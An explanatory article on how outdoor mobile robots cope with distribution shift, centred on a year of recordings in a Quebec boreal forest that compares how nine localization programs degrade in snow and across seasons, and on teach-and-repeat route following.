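# What long outdoor robot deployments reveal about robustness under distribution shift

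## Distribution shift, robustness claims and how outdoor robots find their way

Outdoor mobile robots drive, and sometimes dig, spray or haul, in places such as forests, farms, mines and the surface of Mars, with little or no human steering. Engineers can test only some of the conditions a robot will meet over months outdoors. Light changes with the hour and the season, plants grow, snow and dust settle, ground softens and parts wear. Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a system was built for, trained on or tested in and those it meets in use. A robustness claim is a statement that performance holds under named changes in conditions, to a stated degree and for a stated time. Such claims can be checked against records from long deployments.

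One stretch of forest track in Quebec illustrates how large the effect can be. A half-tonne robot filmed the same spot in January and August 2025, and in *One year in a forest*, Boxan, Lauzon and colleagues (2026) ran both films through DROID-SLAM. This program uses a neural network to estimate a robot's motion from video, and stores a new reference image whenever the picture has shifted enough since the last one. It stored 25 images over ten seconds of driving in August, but only one in January, when smooth snow covered the ground ahead. On the emptiest winter stretches, its estimates of the distance travelled were wrong by more than 30 percent.

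Researchers call the wider problem long-term autonomy. Kunze, Hawes and colleagues (2018) explain how it arises in *Artificial Intelligence for Long-Term Robot Autonomy*. A fully modelled robot in a completely known, static place only has to keep running. Elsewhere, objects move while in the robot's view, parked cars are gone by the next visit, and over longer periods the seasons change and surfaces wear. Most mapping methods of the time were based on the assumption that the world was static.

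### Forms of distribution shift

*A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma et al., 2022) describes distribution shift in the notation of machine learning. Let *x* be an input, such as a camera image, and *y* the correct answer, such as the kind of object in it. Training examples come from one joint distribution p(x, y), and the examples a robot encounters in use come from another. Since p(x, y) equals both p(x) · p(y | x) and p(y) · p(x | y), it matters which factor has changed.

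In covariate shift, the inputs change but the relation between an input and its correct answer stays the same. Sinha and colleagues give the example of a delivery drone that flies at night with a vision model trained on daytime images. A dusting of snow on a forest track has much the same effect, since it changes how a boulder looks but not how the robot should classify it.

In label shift, the frequency of each class changes but its appearance doesn't. Suppose a certain leaf shape is ten times as common among weeds as among crop plants. In a field where 2 percent of plants are weeds, Bayes' rule gives a plant with that leaf a 17 percent chance of being a weed. In a field where 30 percent are weeds, the chance is 81 percent. A weeding robot that keeps its settings from the first field will leave weeds it should remove in the second, even though weeds and crops look the same as they did before.

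Concept shift is a change in the relation between inputs and correct answers, so the same input now calls for a different answer. (Sinha and colleagues use the term more loosely, for any deep change in the process that generates the data; the narrower sense comes from *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025).) For example, the Quebec robot crossed 40 cm of fresh snow without trouble in late November, but in mid-April its wheels spun freely in snow of similar depth. Boxan and colleagues explain that the November snow held together and packed down under the vehicle, whereas the wet April snow was denser and less cohesive, and the wheels dug it away. A rule that judged snow passable at that depth was right in November but wrong in April. The same thing happens on a slope whose soil has loosened since the last visit. Whether this counts as concept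 shift depends partly on the sensors. If the robot could measure cohesion as well as depth, the April snow would be an unfamiliar input instead.

The robot changes too. Sinha and colleagues point to motors and other actuators that degrade slowly, until a learned model of how the robot responds to commands becomes dangerously inaccurate. Sometimes people change the robot deliberately. *Toward Teach and Repeat Across Seasonal Deep Snow Accumulation*, from Norlab, the robotics laboratory at Université Laval, describes a robot that learned its routes on gravel with four tyres, then tried to repeat them on deep snow with four tracks. It could repeat some routes, but got stuck on features such as sharp turns.

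Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, offer a finer division, which suits robots because it follows a single step of interaction with the world. The world is in state *s*, the machine receives an observation *o* and takes an action *a*, the world moves to state *s′*, and a reward *r* scores the result:

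p(s, o, a, s′, r) = p(s) · p(o | s) · p(a | s, o) · p(s′ | s, a) · p(r | s, a, s′)

Each factor can shift by itself, though the first can do so only at the start of a run, because later states follow from earlier ones. Starting from another depot changes this first factor. A dirty lens alters p(o | s), since the same scene now produces a different image. A worn track alters p(s′ | s, a), since the same motor command moves the robot less far. Running the control software at lower numerical precision on a cheaper chip can alter p(a | s, o). A new way of scoring the job changes the last factor. Any of these shifts can happen between training and use, during use, or both, as when a robot tuned in summer is sent out from October to March.

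Two shifts can also cancel each other out in the observations. Wibowo and colleagues imagine an agent that starts on the left 70 percent of the time, with a camera that shows the true side. Later, it starts on the left only 30 percent of the time, and its camera image is mirrored. The camera reports "left" in 70 percent of starts in both periods, so the observation log shows no change until the agent moves and the image moves the wrong way.

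Some outdoor failures occur without distribution shift. Sinha and colleagues note that a model may do badly on rare inputs even when training and deployment data follow the same distribution, because a finite training set contains few examples of them. A condition that appears in one image in 10,000 is more likely than not to be absent from a training set of 5,000 images, but a robot deployed for long enough will eventually encounter it.

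### Estimating motion

Satellite positioning would make navigation easier, but it doesn't work everywhere. In northern forests, the satellites sit low on the horizon, snow-laden branches block their signals, and ice builds up on receivers. Mars has no positioning satellites. So robots rely on odometry, which means estimating how far and in which direction they have moved since their last known position.

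The simplest kind of odometry counts wheel turns. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) describes an optical encoder, which shines light through slits in a disc that turns with the wheel and uses a detector to count the pulses. Turns multiplied by circumference give distance, and the difference between the left and right sides gives the change of heading. Changes in light or scenery don't affect the method, but wheel slip causes errors. If a wheel with a radius of 30 cm spins ten times on ice without moving the robot, it adds nearly 19 metres to the measured distance. Vehicles that steer by driving one side faster than the other slip on every turn, so they usually take their heading from another instrument.

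An inertial measurement unit has gyroscopes, which measure how fast the robot is rotating, and accelerometers, which measure acceleration, including gravity. Software adds up the rotation to get orientation, uses the orientation to subtract gravity, adds up the remaining acceleration to get velocity, and adds up velocity to get position. Errors carry over from each step to the next, and their slow build-up is called drift. If the estimated tilt is off by a tenth of a degree, the software counts about 0.017 m/s² of gravity as horizontal acceleration, which adds about 31 metres of false travel after one minute. This is why ground robots tend to take distance from the wheels and only orientation from the inertial unit. Even then, a heading error of one degree puts the estimated position 1.7 metres to the side after 100 metres of travel.

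Wheel encoders and inertial units are proprioceptive sensors, which measure the robot itself. Exteroceptive sensors measure the surroundings and can correct drift as long as the surroundings provide usable signals.

Visual odometry software picks small, distinctive patches in one camera image, finds them in the next, and solves for the camera movement that would explain how they shifted. A corner of a stone works well because the patch matches in only one position. A straight edge is worse because the patch matches equally well anywhere along it. On smooth snow, sand or fresh concrete, a patch looks like all its neighbours, so the software has nothing distinctive to track.

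Texture on nearby ground matters most for measuring how far a robot has moved. When a camera moves one metre sideways, a stone five metres away shifts by about 11 degrees in the view, while a tree 500 metres away shifts by about a tenth of a degree. Distant trees are therefore useful for measuring rotation but poor for measuring distance travelled. Stereo cameras, which use two lenses side by side, also measure depth less accurately at long range. They calculate depth as *Z = fB/d*, where *f* is the focal length in pixels, *B* is the gap between the lenses and *d* is the difference in a point's position between the two images. With *f* = 1,000 pixels and *B* = 12 cm, a half-pixel error in *d* changes the depth estimate by about 10 cm at five metres and about 10 metres at 50 metres. Snow hides the nearby points, leaving only the distant ones, and is bright enough to overexpose the image.

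Roboticists have long known about this. *Improving Visual Feature Extraction in Glacial Environments* (2019) describes Nomad, a NASA-funded robot that searched for meteorites in Antarctica. Nomad's team reported that its stereo cameras did not produce depth maps dense enough for navigation in any conditions.

Lidar avoids the lighting problem by supplying its own light. It fires laser pulses and measures the time *t* each takes to return. The distance is *ct*/2, where *c* is the speed of light, so an echo from ten metres arrives after about 67 billionths of a second. Thousands of these distances form a cloud of points. A common method estimates motion by pairing each point with its nearest neighbour in the previous cloud and computing the movement that best aligns the pairs, then repeating both steps until the estimate stops changing. Lidar relies on the shape of its surroundings rather than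 the visual texture a camera needs. Between two high, even snowbanks, the cloud looks almost the same one metre further on, so matching provides little information about forward motion.

Radar works similarly but uses radio waves. The rotating radars that Boxan and colleagues discuss scan a flat plane, which suits roads. When the robot tips over the edge of a slope, one side of the scan hits the ground and the other points at the sky. Moderate rain or snowfall affects lidar and radar less than one might expect. Both have more trouble when snowbanks change the shape of the landscape.

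### Maps and places seen before

All odometry drifts, because each estimate builds on the one before. With an error of 1 percent, a robot that drives a two-kilometre loop will return to its starting point with a position estimate that is 20 metres off.

Simultaneous localization and mapping (SLAM) means building a map while estimating one's position in it. Many SLAM systems use loop closure, which means recognising a previously visited place and using the match to correct accumulated error. They usually store the robot's path as a graph, where each node is a past position and each link is a measured movement between two positions. A loop closure adds a link between positions far apart in time, and an optimiser then adjusts all the nodes to fit the links as closely as possible. This spreads the 20 metres of error along the loop and mostly removes it.

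All of this depends on the match being correct. Forest roads look much alike, and a false match can link two places hundreds of metres apart. The optimiser then distorts the whole map to fit. Many systems accept or reject matches using a fixed threshold tuned by hand, often on city streets.

A robot can instead keep an old map and find its position in it, which is localization in the strict sense. Each successful match to the map removes the accumulated drift, and the robot does not need to build a new map every time. This approach suits mines and forestry companies, which mostly run vehicles on fixed routes. In one version, called teach and repeat, a human drives a route once and the robot then drives it again by itself. However, the map becomes outdated as things along the route grow, melt or pile up after the day of mapping.

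In the year of forest recordings by Boxan and colleagues, wheels and an inertial unit alone outperformed every camera and radar method on average. Adding layers should reduce error, because sensors that observe the surroundings correct the wheel estimates, loop closure corrects the estimates from those sensors, and an existing map anchors the combined result. But Boxan and colleagues warn that each layer also adds new ways to fail.

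### What a robustness claim has to state

"Robust to seasonal change" is too vague to check. A checkable claim might be that the robot repeats a taught two-kilometre forest route every working day from June to March, in snow up to one metre deep, staying within 50 cm of the route, with at most one human intervention per ten kilometres. Any stop of more than five minutes would count as a failure. This version specifies the change, the measure, the period, the amount of human help and what counts as failure. Leaving out any of these would make the claim easier to satisfy.

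Researchers who claim robustness should specify the kind of change they mean, because robustness to one kind transfers poorly to another. Wibowo and colleagues compared published benchmark results and ran small simulated experiments, and found that the ranking of methods varied with which part of the machine's interaction with its environment had changed. None of the studies they mapped had tested a change in how the machine observes the world, such as a dirty lens or low sun for an outdoor robot.

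Some measures can make a program's position estimates look more accurate than they are. One common measure compares the length of the estimated path with the length of the true one. Boxan and colleagues point out that a program reporting steady forward motion while the robot turns would score almost perfectly on it. For most of their comparisons, they use the distance between the estimated and true end positions, as a share of the distance covered.

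The percentage of distance a robot drives itself does not show how often people intervened. An intervention is a human taking over, moving, resetting or rescuing the robot during a task. If a robot drives itself for 99 percent of 100 kilometres, people could have handled the remaining kilometre in one difficult stretch or in a hundred rescues of ten metres each, which would require someone to follow the robot all day. In the Quebec study, people drove most of the runs, so its figures concern position estimates and are weaker evidence of whether the robot could have completed the routes alone.

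Boxan and colleagues count a run as failed if the program stops producing estimates before 95 percent of the run's duration has passed. A program that reaches the end with a wildly wrong position has not failed by this rule, but the mistake appears in its error figure. The main error averages exclude failed runs, so a method that crashes on the hard days can still have a low average error. Anyone comparing methods therefore has to consider failures and average error together.

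The same authors propose a vocabulary for what happens over time, borrowed from the mechanics of materials. A stressor acts on a system for a long time, as snow cover or wear does. A disturbance is a short event, such as a collision or a sun flare in the lens. The two lie on a continuum, and rain can be either. The baseline is nominal performance, the result that a method's authors report on their own data or benchmark. What matters is how error departs from it:

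- A *fragile* system fails soon after a disturbance or under stress, often with error that grows faster than in proportion to time.
- A *brittle* system is a fragile one that fails without warning, which makes it the riskiest to deploy.
- A *sensitive* system, a milder member of the fragile family, degrades in a straight line.
- A *robust* system keeps up a degree of performance, and its error grows more slowly than in proportion to time.
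- A *resilient* system recovers afterwards. Recovery is elastic if the error returns to its nominal value; in the fully plastic case none of the lost performance comes back.

Suppose three systems each gain one percentage point of error in the first month of winter, so that they look the same at that point. If error grows with the square root of time in the first system, linearly in the second and with the square of time in the third, they will have gained two, four and sixteen points by the end of the fourth month. Boxan and colleagues therefore ask for tests long enough for performance to settle, since a short test may make a fragile system look stable. Resilience takes even longer to establish, because testers also have to observe the recovery.

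A robustness claim needs a level of performance as well as a growth rate, because a system whose error jumps to 20 percent in the first week and stays there has a flat curve but is useless. Boxan and colleagues treat the words as qualitative. In a forest, the cold, snow, slipping tracks and low sun arrive together, and one can rarely tell which of them caused a given error.

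## A year of recordings in a boreal forest

The Quebec recordings come from Forêt Montmorency, a boreal forest 80 km north of Quebec City that gets about six metres of snow a year, the most in the province. Between November 2024 and November 2025, researchers from Norlab took the robot along the same six routes up to twelve times each, covering 64 km over 35 days in the field. They then tested how well nine navigation programs could work out from the data where the robot had been. *FoMo* (Boxan, Jeanson and colleagues, 2025) describes the recordings, which anyone can download.

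The shortest route is a 300-metre paved loop near buildings, and the longest covers 2.2 km of forest road and stone quarry. Two routes leave the trail, one going up and down steep, overgrown slopes and the other crossing a creek and a field of boulders. The robot carried a forward-facing stereo camera, a single rear-facing camera, lidar, a rotating radar and inertial units. Three satellite receivers on its frame, corrected afterwards with data from a fixed receiver nearby, provided reference positions. These were accurate to centimetres on open roads and tens of centimetres under trees. Because the receivers need a view of the sky, the team favoured wide forest roads, so the recordings underrepresent the dense forest a logging machine would encounter.

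Over the year, the air temperature ranged from −34 °C to 25 °C, but the robot recorded only on days when the average was between −19 °C and 18 °C. Snow lay on the ground for five months. It was more than a metre deep on 10 March, and the ploughed banks beside some roads were over three metres high.

Most earlier recordings that span the seasons came from cars. Oxford RobotCar (2017) covers 1,000 km of city driving over a year, and Boreas (2023) covers 350 km in and around Toronto. The off-road collections that Boxan and colleagues compare with their own are shorter or cover milder conditions, and none includes radar. FinnForest has 33 km of forest road but few return visits, and Wild-Places has 33 km of forest where the seasons change little. In a survey of long-term mapping and localization methods, only 8 percent addressed seasons.

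### Published error and field error

The baseline, which is the simplest of the nine programs, takes distance from the wheels and orientation from an inertial unit. Three programs use lidar: KISS-SLAM, 2Fast-2Lamaa and Norlab's own WILN. Two use radar: Radar Teach and Repeat, and Navtech-Radar-SLAM, which adds loop closure to an odometry method called ORORA. The other three, ORB-SLAM3, cuVSLAM and DROID-SLAM, use the stereo camera. The team ran all nine offline and fed them every sensor frame in order, so no program lost data to a slow computer or network, as can happen on a robot in the field.

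The satellite receivers gave positions but no reliable orientations, so the team devised an error measure that uses only positions. It divides each drive into windows whose ends are 100 to 300 metres apart in a straight line. For each window, the software shifts and rotates the estimated path to fit the true one over the second half of the previous window. It then divides the gap between the estimated and true end points by the straight-line distance between the window's ends. A gap of 3.6 metres at the end of a 100-metre window is an error of 3.6 percent. Runs in which a program stopped early count towards a separate failure rate instead.

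The baseline's error averaged 3.6 percent. It was lowest on the paved loop and highest on the two off-trail routes, at 5.6 and 5.4 percent, where the wheels slipped on steep ground.

Most of the other programs had much larger errors in Quebec than their developers had reported on earlier recordings. *2Fast-2Lamaa* (Le Gentil, Falque and colleagues, 2024) used Boreas, a set of drives along a suburban route, some of them in snowstorms, in heavy rain or at night. *ORORA* (Lim, Han and colleagues, 2023) used recordings from city streets. *cuVSLAM* (Korovko, Slepichev and colleagues, 2025) used KITTI, a standard set of car recordings, and EuRoC, which was recorded by small drones flying indoors. The Quebec team chose the published figures below for comparison.

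| Program | Sensors | Published error | Quebec, odometry only | Quebec, with loop closure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Wheels, inertial unit | – | 3.6% | – |
| KISS-SLAM | Lidar | 0.61% (KITTI) | under 1% | slightly higher |
| 2Fast-2Lamaa | Lidar, inertial unit | 0.3% (Boreas) | 1.6% | 1.4% |
| cuVSLAM | Stereo camera | 0.29% (EuRoC) | 8.7% | 8.7% |
| ORORA / Navtech-Radar-SLAM | Radar | 4.05% (MulRan, city streets) | 13% | about 57% |
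| DROID-SLAM | Stereo camera | – | about 14% | about 14% |
| ORB-SLAM3 | Stereo camera, inertial unit | 0.6% (EuRoC) | 16% or 26% | about 4% |

All the lidar programs beat the baseline on average, with their largest gains on the off-trail routes. Without loop closure, no camera or radar program beat the baseline on average. cuVSLAM beat it on one off-trail route and ORB-SLAM3 beat it on the other, but each did worse than the baseline on every other route.

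ORB-SLAM3 has two odometry figures because the study's results conflict. According to the study's text, loop closure cut the program's excess error over the baseline from 22 percentage points to 0.5, which implies an odometry error of about 26 percent. But the route-by-route table gives an average reduction of only 12 points, which would put the odometry error nearer 16 percent. The six route figures do average 12, so the table is internally consistent. On either reading, loop closure reduced error a great deal, mostly on the longest route, where three correct matches removed 45.5 points.

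The ratio of field error to published error is a poor guide to which program to use. ORORA's error roughly tripled in the field and 2Fast-2Lamaa's grew about fivefold, but after 100 metres ORORA would be 13 metres off and 2Fast-2Lamaa less than two.

Radar odometry had trouble mainly when the robot turned or tilted. ORORA doesn't use a gyroscope and lost track of the robot's heading in sharp turns. Radar Teach and Repeat uses one but still drifted in orientation, and it failed in 17 percent of its runs, more than any other odometry method. Most of those failures happened at one creek crossing, where the robot pitched downhill and the program had too few radar points to match.

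Kolhe, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found a similar weakness in *Pushing Radar Odometry Beyond the Pavement*, where they ran ORORA on recordings from a robot of the same model on other terrain. Its error was 6 percent on a paved route with few landmarks and 4 percent on gravel and forest trails. On a third route, which repeatedly left the trail, the error reached 47 percent and the program did not finish. They explain that radar programs built for city streets discard ground echoes as occasional errors, but on rough terrain those echoes are present much of the time. Supplying an inertial estimate to a simple radar program of their own cut the error to 1 percent on the first route and 3 percent on the second. On the third route, the error was 12 percent, compared with 2 percent for a version that used the inertial unit only to correct for rotation.

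Lim and colleagues had claimed robustness to false matches and described radar as relatively robust to weather and light, but neither claim covers a radar that tips towards the ground.

### Snow and the lower half of the image

The camera programs had a different problem. A camera needs features on nearby ground to measure distance, and that ground appears in the lower half of the image. ORB-SLAM3 detected 56 percent of its features there in summer but 1.8 percent in winter, when the rest were along the tree line.

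To relate this to error, the team compared the estimated and true lengths of ten-metre stretches of road. They grouped the results by the number of features the program found in the lower half of the image or, for DROID-SLAM, by its neural network's confidence in that region. The ranges below run from the median error of the best group to that of the worst.

| Program | Share in lower half, summer | Share in lower half, winter | Length error, summer | Length error, winter |
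|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORB-SLAM3 | 56% | 1.8% | 0.7–1.0% | 1.3–2.5% |
| cuVSLAM | 74.5% | 0.8% | 1.3–1.9% | 1.9–7.4% |
| DROID-SLAM | 41% | 2.9% | 3.8% | 2.2–43.7% |

Smooth, untouched snow causes the problem, not winter alone. In the DROID-SLAM row, the error for the best winter group was lower than the summer error. The images in that group mostly came from ploughed roads, places where the robot faced a rough snowbank, or stretches where another vehicle had left tracks. In a limited test, the team also counted features in the rear camera's images and found a much smaller winter decline, because that camera pointed at the robot's own tracks.

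Korovko and colleagues designed cuVSLAM to avoid this kind of clustering. The program divides each image into a grid and picks the sharpest points in every cell, so that its features are spread roughly evenly. This did not work on snow. One likely reason is that even the sharpest point in a snowy cell can be too faint to follow, so it is lost in a later step that compares each point's surroundings from frame to frame and drops the point if they stop matching.

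ORB-SLAM3 lost nearly as large a share of its low features as cuVSLAM, but its length error rose far less. Unlike the other two camera programs, it also used the inertial unit in these tests, which may have helped it through the empty stretches. The study did not test this by running ORB-SLAM3 without the inertial unit.

Other sensors changed less with the seasons. WILN's median length error stayed under 0.6 percent in summer, autumn and winter. The baseline's rose from under 0.9 percent in summer to 1.8 percent in both autumn and winter. Radar showed no clear seasonal difference, so its large errors on longer stretches need another explanation, such as the turns and slopes. (Length error ignores direction, which is why all these figures are lower than those in the first table.)

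Rovers on Mars have lost visual texture in the same way, on sand.

### False loop closures

Loop closure hardly changed the results for four of the six programs that used it, greatly improved ORB-SLAM3, and ruined Navtech-Radar-SLAM.

Navtech-Radar-SLAM reduces each radar scan to a compact summary and looks for earlier scans with a similar one. On the paved loop, which has buildings around it, this cut the error by 3.6 percentage points. In 48 runs on the other five routes, the program reported 9,860 of these matches, called loop closures, where the team had expected 58. The two numbers are not directly comparable, because one real return to a place can set off several detections, but the team judged the vast majority of the matches false. The radar scans only a flat slice of the forest at coarse resolution, so its scans contain little that distinguishes one road from another, and the program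 accepts any match above a fixed threshold. Averaged over the six routes, loop closure increased the error by 44 percentage points.

DROID-SLAM made even more false matches, with about 22,000 detections on each of the two longest routes, but its average error rose by only half a point. Its network gives every match a confidence weight, so a doubtful one barely changes the map. The two programs' results differed because of how much a single match could affect each program's map.

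ORB-SLAM3 was more selective, reporting 42 loop closures where the team expected 77, but these removed most of its drift. cuVSLAM found 12, which had no measurable effect. 2Fast-2Lamaa improved most on the paved loop, where it had found no loop closures, so the team credits the smoothing from re-optimising the whole path.

The season made little difference to the programs, which recognised places poorly all year round. The team concluded that the forest's uniform appearance masked any further effect of snow.

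### Maps from another season

To test localization across seasons, the team built maps from recordings made on 26 June, 14 October and 29 January, then ran five programs to find the robot's position in each map using recordings from 20 August, 21 November and 10 March. The team used the two longest routes, about 4 km in all. The robot started within a metre of the map's starting point, and the programs could not update a map between seasons. As a control, the team also ran each program on the same recording used to build the map.

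2Fast-2Lamaa did best, with errors that stayed close to those of its ordinary odometry and exceeded 2 percent in only two combinations, both involving winter. It also stopped early in some runs on the November recording, which the team attributes to a probable software fault because nothing unusual appears in the data. Le Gentil and colleagues had already seen a mild form of the seasonal problem on Boreas. They built their map from a snow-free drive, and on snowy days the car's estimated vertical position was off by up to 13 cm, partly because the snow had raised the ground.

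WILN usually reached the end of the route, but its estimates were sometimes useless by then. With a summer map and winter data, its error was 44.5 percent. The study describes the program as surprisingly stable with maps several months old, which is true in the sense that it usually kept running. However, when the map and data were both from winter, it completed only two-thirds of the distance on average.

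Boxan and colleagues ran Norlab's lidar program on many pairs of recordings from one route. The large errors came with the January and March recordings, when ploughs had built high banks along the road. A lidar detects these banks as solid walls, and they are gone by June. Snow depth does not explain the errors, since 40 cm of fresh snow in late November caused no more error than summer foliage.

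Radar Teach and Repeat lost its position at the start in almost every combination that included winter data. The exception was a summer map with winter data, where it kept its position for a tenth of the route. When the program loses its position, it continues on odometry, so the robot would keep driving while its position estimate drifted.

The camera programs did worst. cuVSLAM searches only near its expected starting position, and it could start only in maps made from the same recording. ORB-SLAM3 lost track within 100 metres whenever the map came from a different day. It also completed only one of its three controls. The October control failed when the sun flared in the lens during a sharp turn, and the January one failed when the robot climbed from the road onto a snowbank.

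ORB-SLAM3 had looked like one of the best programs in an earlier evaluation on the same recordings. Boxan and colleagues gave four programs a map from January and tested them on nine recordings from one route. On the October recording, ORB-SLAM3 had an error of 0.9 percent, compared with 46.5 percent for Norlab's lidar program. That test allowed ORB-SLAM3 to fall back on odometry when it could not locate itself in the map, and to correct its drift by closing loops within the new drive. It may therefore have achieved 0.9 percent with little help from the January map, but Boxan and colleagues do not determine whether it did. The earlier test is fairer for a robot that only needs an accurate path, while the later test matters more for one that has to follow a stored route.

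The label "same season" also needs care because it can cover recordings from different years. The October map is from 2025, but the only November recording of these routes that fits the date is from 2024, so the autumn pair was recorded almost eleven months apart, compared with 40 days for the winter pair.

### How far the results carry

The gap between published and field errors has several possible causes besides forest and snow. The Quebec robot had different sensors from the vehicles and drones in the original tests, and it turns abruptly because it steers by driving one side faster than the other. The team also kept each program's original settings unless the program failed on the 300-metre paved loop, while Le Gentil and colleagues adjusted several settings for each dataset, including the map resolution. A forestry company would presumably tune its software too, but in its first August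 it would have no January data to use.

The paved loop gives a rough check on this. It has no steep slopes, few slippery patches and plenty of landmarks, but Radar Teach and Repeat and DROID-SLAM both did worse than the baseline there. Some of their poor performance must therefore come from the vehicle, the sensors or the settings.

The error measure also differs from the usual one. Benchmarks based on KITTI use windows of up to 800 metres and divide the error by the distance driven, whereas the Quebec team stopped at 300 metres and divided by the straight-line distance. If 300 metres of winding road end 200 metres from where they began, a six-metre error is 2 percent of the distance driven but 3 percent of the straight-line distance. KITTI's longer windows give heading errors more room to grow, so the two differences have opposite effects, and the net effect is probably modest. When Boxan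 and colleagues applied KITTI-style windows to the wheel-and-inertial baseline on one route, they got between 3.4 and 5 percent on eight of nine recording days, close to the 3.6 percent average under the newer measure. The change of measure could not account for a thirtyfold gap like cuVSLAM's.

This kind of baseline also does well outside Quebec. On the Boreas leaderboard, a program that used only a wheel encoder and a gyroscope had an error of 0.54 percent, the same as one of the lidar programs. But the baseline can be inaccurate in snow. On 29 January, the Quebec robot repeatedly got stuck with its tracks spinning, and the baseline's error on that route rose to 15.3 percent.

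Comparisons between seasons are more reliable than comparisons with published figures because the robot, cameras and software stayed the same. But the team fitted tracks for the January and March recordings, so both the vehicle and the scenery differed between winter and summer. The tracks could affect wheel odometry and vibration, but they cannot explain why image features vanish from smooth snow and reappear in ruts.

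Few of the recordings are from spring. Only five of the 60 runs took place in April or May, and none of those were on the two longest routes. Twelve runs are missing from a complete set of 72, and the gaps are not random. The team lost five runs to batteries, four to melting snow, and three to the cross-country skiing season. The recordings therefore leave out some of the conditions in which the robot could not drive at all.

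These results all come from one forest in one year. In Radio Canada International's *Researchers head to Nunavut to assess Arctic challenges for robots*, Norlab's director, François Pomerleau, compares the Arctic to a very cold desert and says its challenges "will be very different from in Quebec". The false loop closures might well recur in any uniform forest. The seasonal figures depend more on local snowfall and how people clear the roads.

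People drove most of the runs, so a bad position estimate rarely had consequences. If the software had been steering, an error of a few metres could have taken the robot off the road, where its sensors would have recorded things that were not on any map. The drivers also dealt with trouble that better localization would not have prevented. The robot got stuck in snow 62 times, about once per kilometre, and the drivers had to rock it back and forth to free it. Most of this happened on uphill stretches during one January deployment. The robot hit boulders and small trees 18 times, and ran into a gate and a signpost. Driving on tracks in winter used about twice as much power as driving on wheels in summer, and battery failures ended three outings early. At −25 °C the rear camera's automatic exposure failed, and the camera produced a stream of white images. On one route, bushes cut back in winter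 had grown to two metres by summer.

An autonomous robot would have needed either a way to handle each of these events or a person nearby. In March 2025 the team had the robot try to repeat one of the routes by itself, using recordings up to 113 days old.

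## Robots that drive a taught route again months later

When a navigation program steers a robot instead of running on a recording, it affects what the sensors record next. If the estimated position is half a metre too far to the right, the controller steers half a metre to the left, and the next scan comes from a spot where nobody drove during teaching. That scan may match the map less well, which can make the next estimate worse.

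During the March 2025 trial in Quebec, the radar tilted with the robot on a short descent between two snowbanks, and the estimated position drifted to the right of the path. The controller then drove the robot off the path to correct an error that did not exist. On the flat ground beyond, the scans matched again and the robot returned to the path.

Steering along the taught path can also make localization easier, because a robot that stays within a few centimetres of the path gets nearly the same views as before. The Quebec recordings used to test old maps, by contrast, came from anywhere within a corridor ten metres wide. Tests on recordings can therefore be too pessimistic as well as too optimistic. Gridseth and Barfoot (2021), in *Keeping an Eye on Things*, tested their software both on recordings and on a robot driving itself. They warn that good localization on datasets does not guarantee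 successful driving, which also depends on odometry and on the controller that follows the path.

### How a robot repeats a route

In the teaching phase, a person drives the route while the software stores a map and the path taken. Furgale and Barfoot (2010), in *Visual teach and repeat for long‐range rover autonomy*, did this with a stereo camera as the only sensor and stored the route as a series of small overlapping maps. The mapped route may bend slightly the wrong way over a kilometre, but this does no harm because the robot only needs to know its offset from the nearest map.

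In the repeat phase, the robot goes through the same cycle again and again:

1. Odometry predicts how far the robot has moved since the last successful match.
2. The software loads the part of the map nearest to that position and matches the current image or scan against it.
3. The match gives the robot's offset from the taught path, such as 12 cm to the left and two degrees off in heading.
4. The controller converts the offset into wheel speeds that bring the robot back to the path.
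5. If the match fails, the robot continues on odometry and tries again a moment later.

Gridseth and Barfoot's system needs at least six matched points for step 3.

WILN, the lidar program from the Quebec tests, works differently in one respect: it keeps a single map of the whole route. Baril, Deschênes and colleagues (2022), in *Kilometer-scale autonomous navigation in subarctic forests*, explain how it matches a scan to that map. It uses the usual nearest-neighbour pairing, but drops the 30 percent of pairs that are farthest apart. For scan points *p* paired with map points *q*, it looks for the position that minimises

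e = Σ *w* · [(*p* − *q*) · *n*]²

Here *n* is the direction perpendicular to the surface at *q*, and *w* is 1 for the pairs the algorithm keeps and 0 for the rest. Only distance perpendicular to a surface counts, so sliding a scan along a flat wall doesn't increase the error. On a narrow forest trail, the trees on either side act much like two walls. Baril and colleagues saw the estimated position jump forward by up to half a metre on such trails, and found it better constrained at trail crossings and a bridge, where the line of trees breaks.

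Plant growth and snow make a stored route's map out of date over weeks, and moving shadows can do so within hours if the robot relies on a camera. The ground can also become impassable while the map still matches. Basic teach and repeat assumes that the taught path is still passable and cannot detect when it isn't. WILN, for example, has no obstacle avoidance. A repeat can therefore fail because the robot cannot determine its position or because it can no longer drive the taught path.

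### Cameras, from ten hours to a season

Furgale and Barfoot tested their system in the Canadian High Arctic, where the robot repeated routes up to ten hours after being taught them. According to Baril and colleagues' review of this work, changing light was the main limit.

Paton, MacTavish and colleagues (2015), in *It's not easy seeing green*, addressed this with colour-constant images. Their software combines the three colour values of each pixel so that changes in daylight largely cancel out, and a stone looks much the same in sun and shade. The team mapped a one-kilometre route once, at midday. Over four days, the robot repeated the route 26 times between sunrise and sunset, through sand, grass and woods, and drove itself for more than 99.9 percent of the distance. The method kept a map usable for days instead of hours, but it still needed daylight.

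In *Expanding the Limits of Vision‐based Localization for Long‐term Route‐following Autonomy*, Paton, Pomerleau and colleagues (2017) added more stereo cameras to widen the view. They also report more than 99.9 percent autonomy over 26 km, though the two totals probably overlap. But in deep snow on a 250-metre path, nearly all the usable features lay on the horizon, so the position estimates were poor and the steering became unstable. The same shortage of nearby features later appeared in the Quebec recordings, but here it affected the robot's driving.

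The next step was multi-experience localization, in which the robot stores images from every repeat of the route as well as the first drive, instead of relying on a single map. A view in May may have little in common with the map from January, but it resembles yesterday's view, which resembled the one from the day before, and so on back to the taught path. The store grows with every drive, so the software cannot search all of it in real time. In *Selective memory*, MacTavish, Paton and Barfoot (2018) used a method from recommender systems, which suggest films based on what people with similar tastes have liked, to pick the few past drives most relevant to the current view. In a 100-day field experiment, they used it to repeat a route by day and night through snow, spring and summer.

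The robot kept adding fresh images during this experiment, so it did not test a 100-day-old map by itself. Baril and colleagues point out that the method works only as long as the robot drives the route more often than the route's appearance changes. As an example of the effort involved, UTIAS, the University of Toronto's aerospace institute, collected a public dataset with this kind of system by driving a 160-metre loop 136 times between 31 January and 27 May 2017, slightly more than once a day. A robot stored from December to March would miss the intermediate views, and a single snowstorm can change the scene more overnight than a month of spring growth does.

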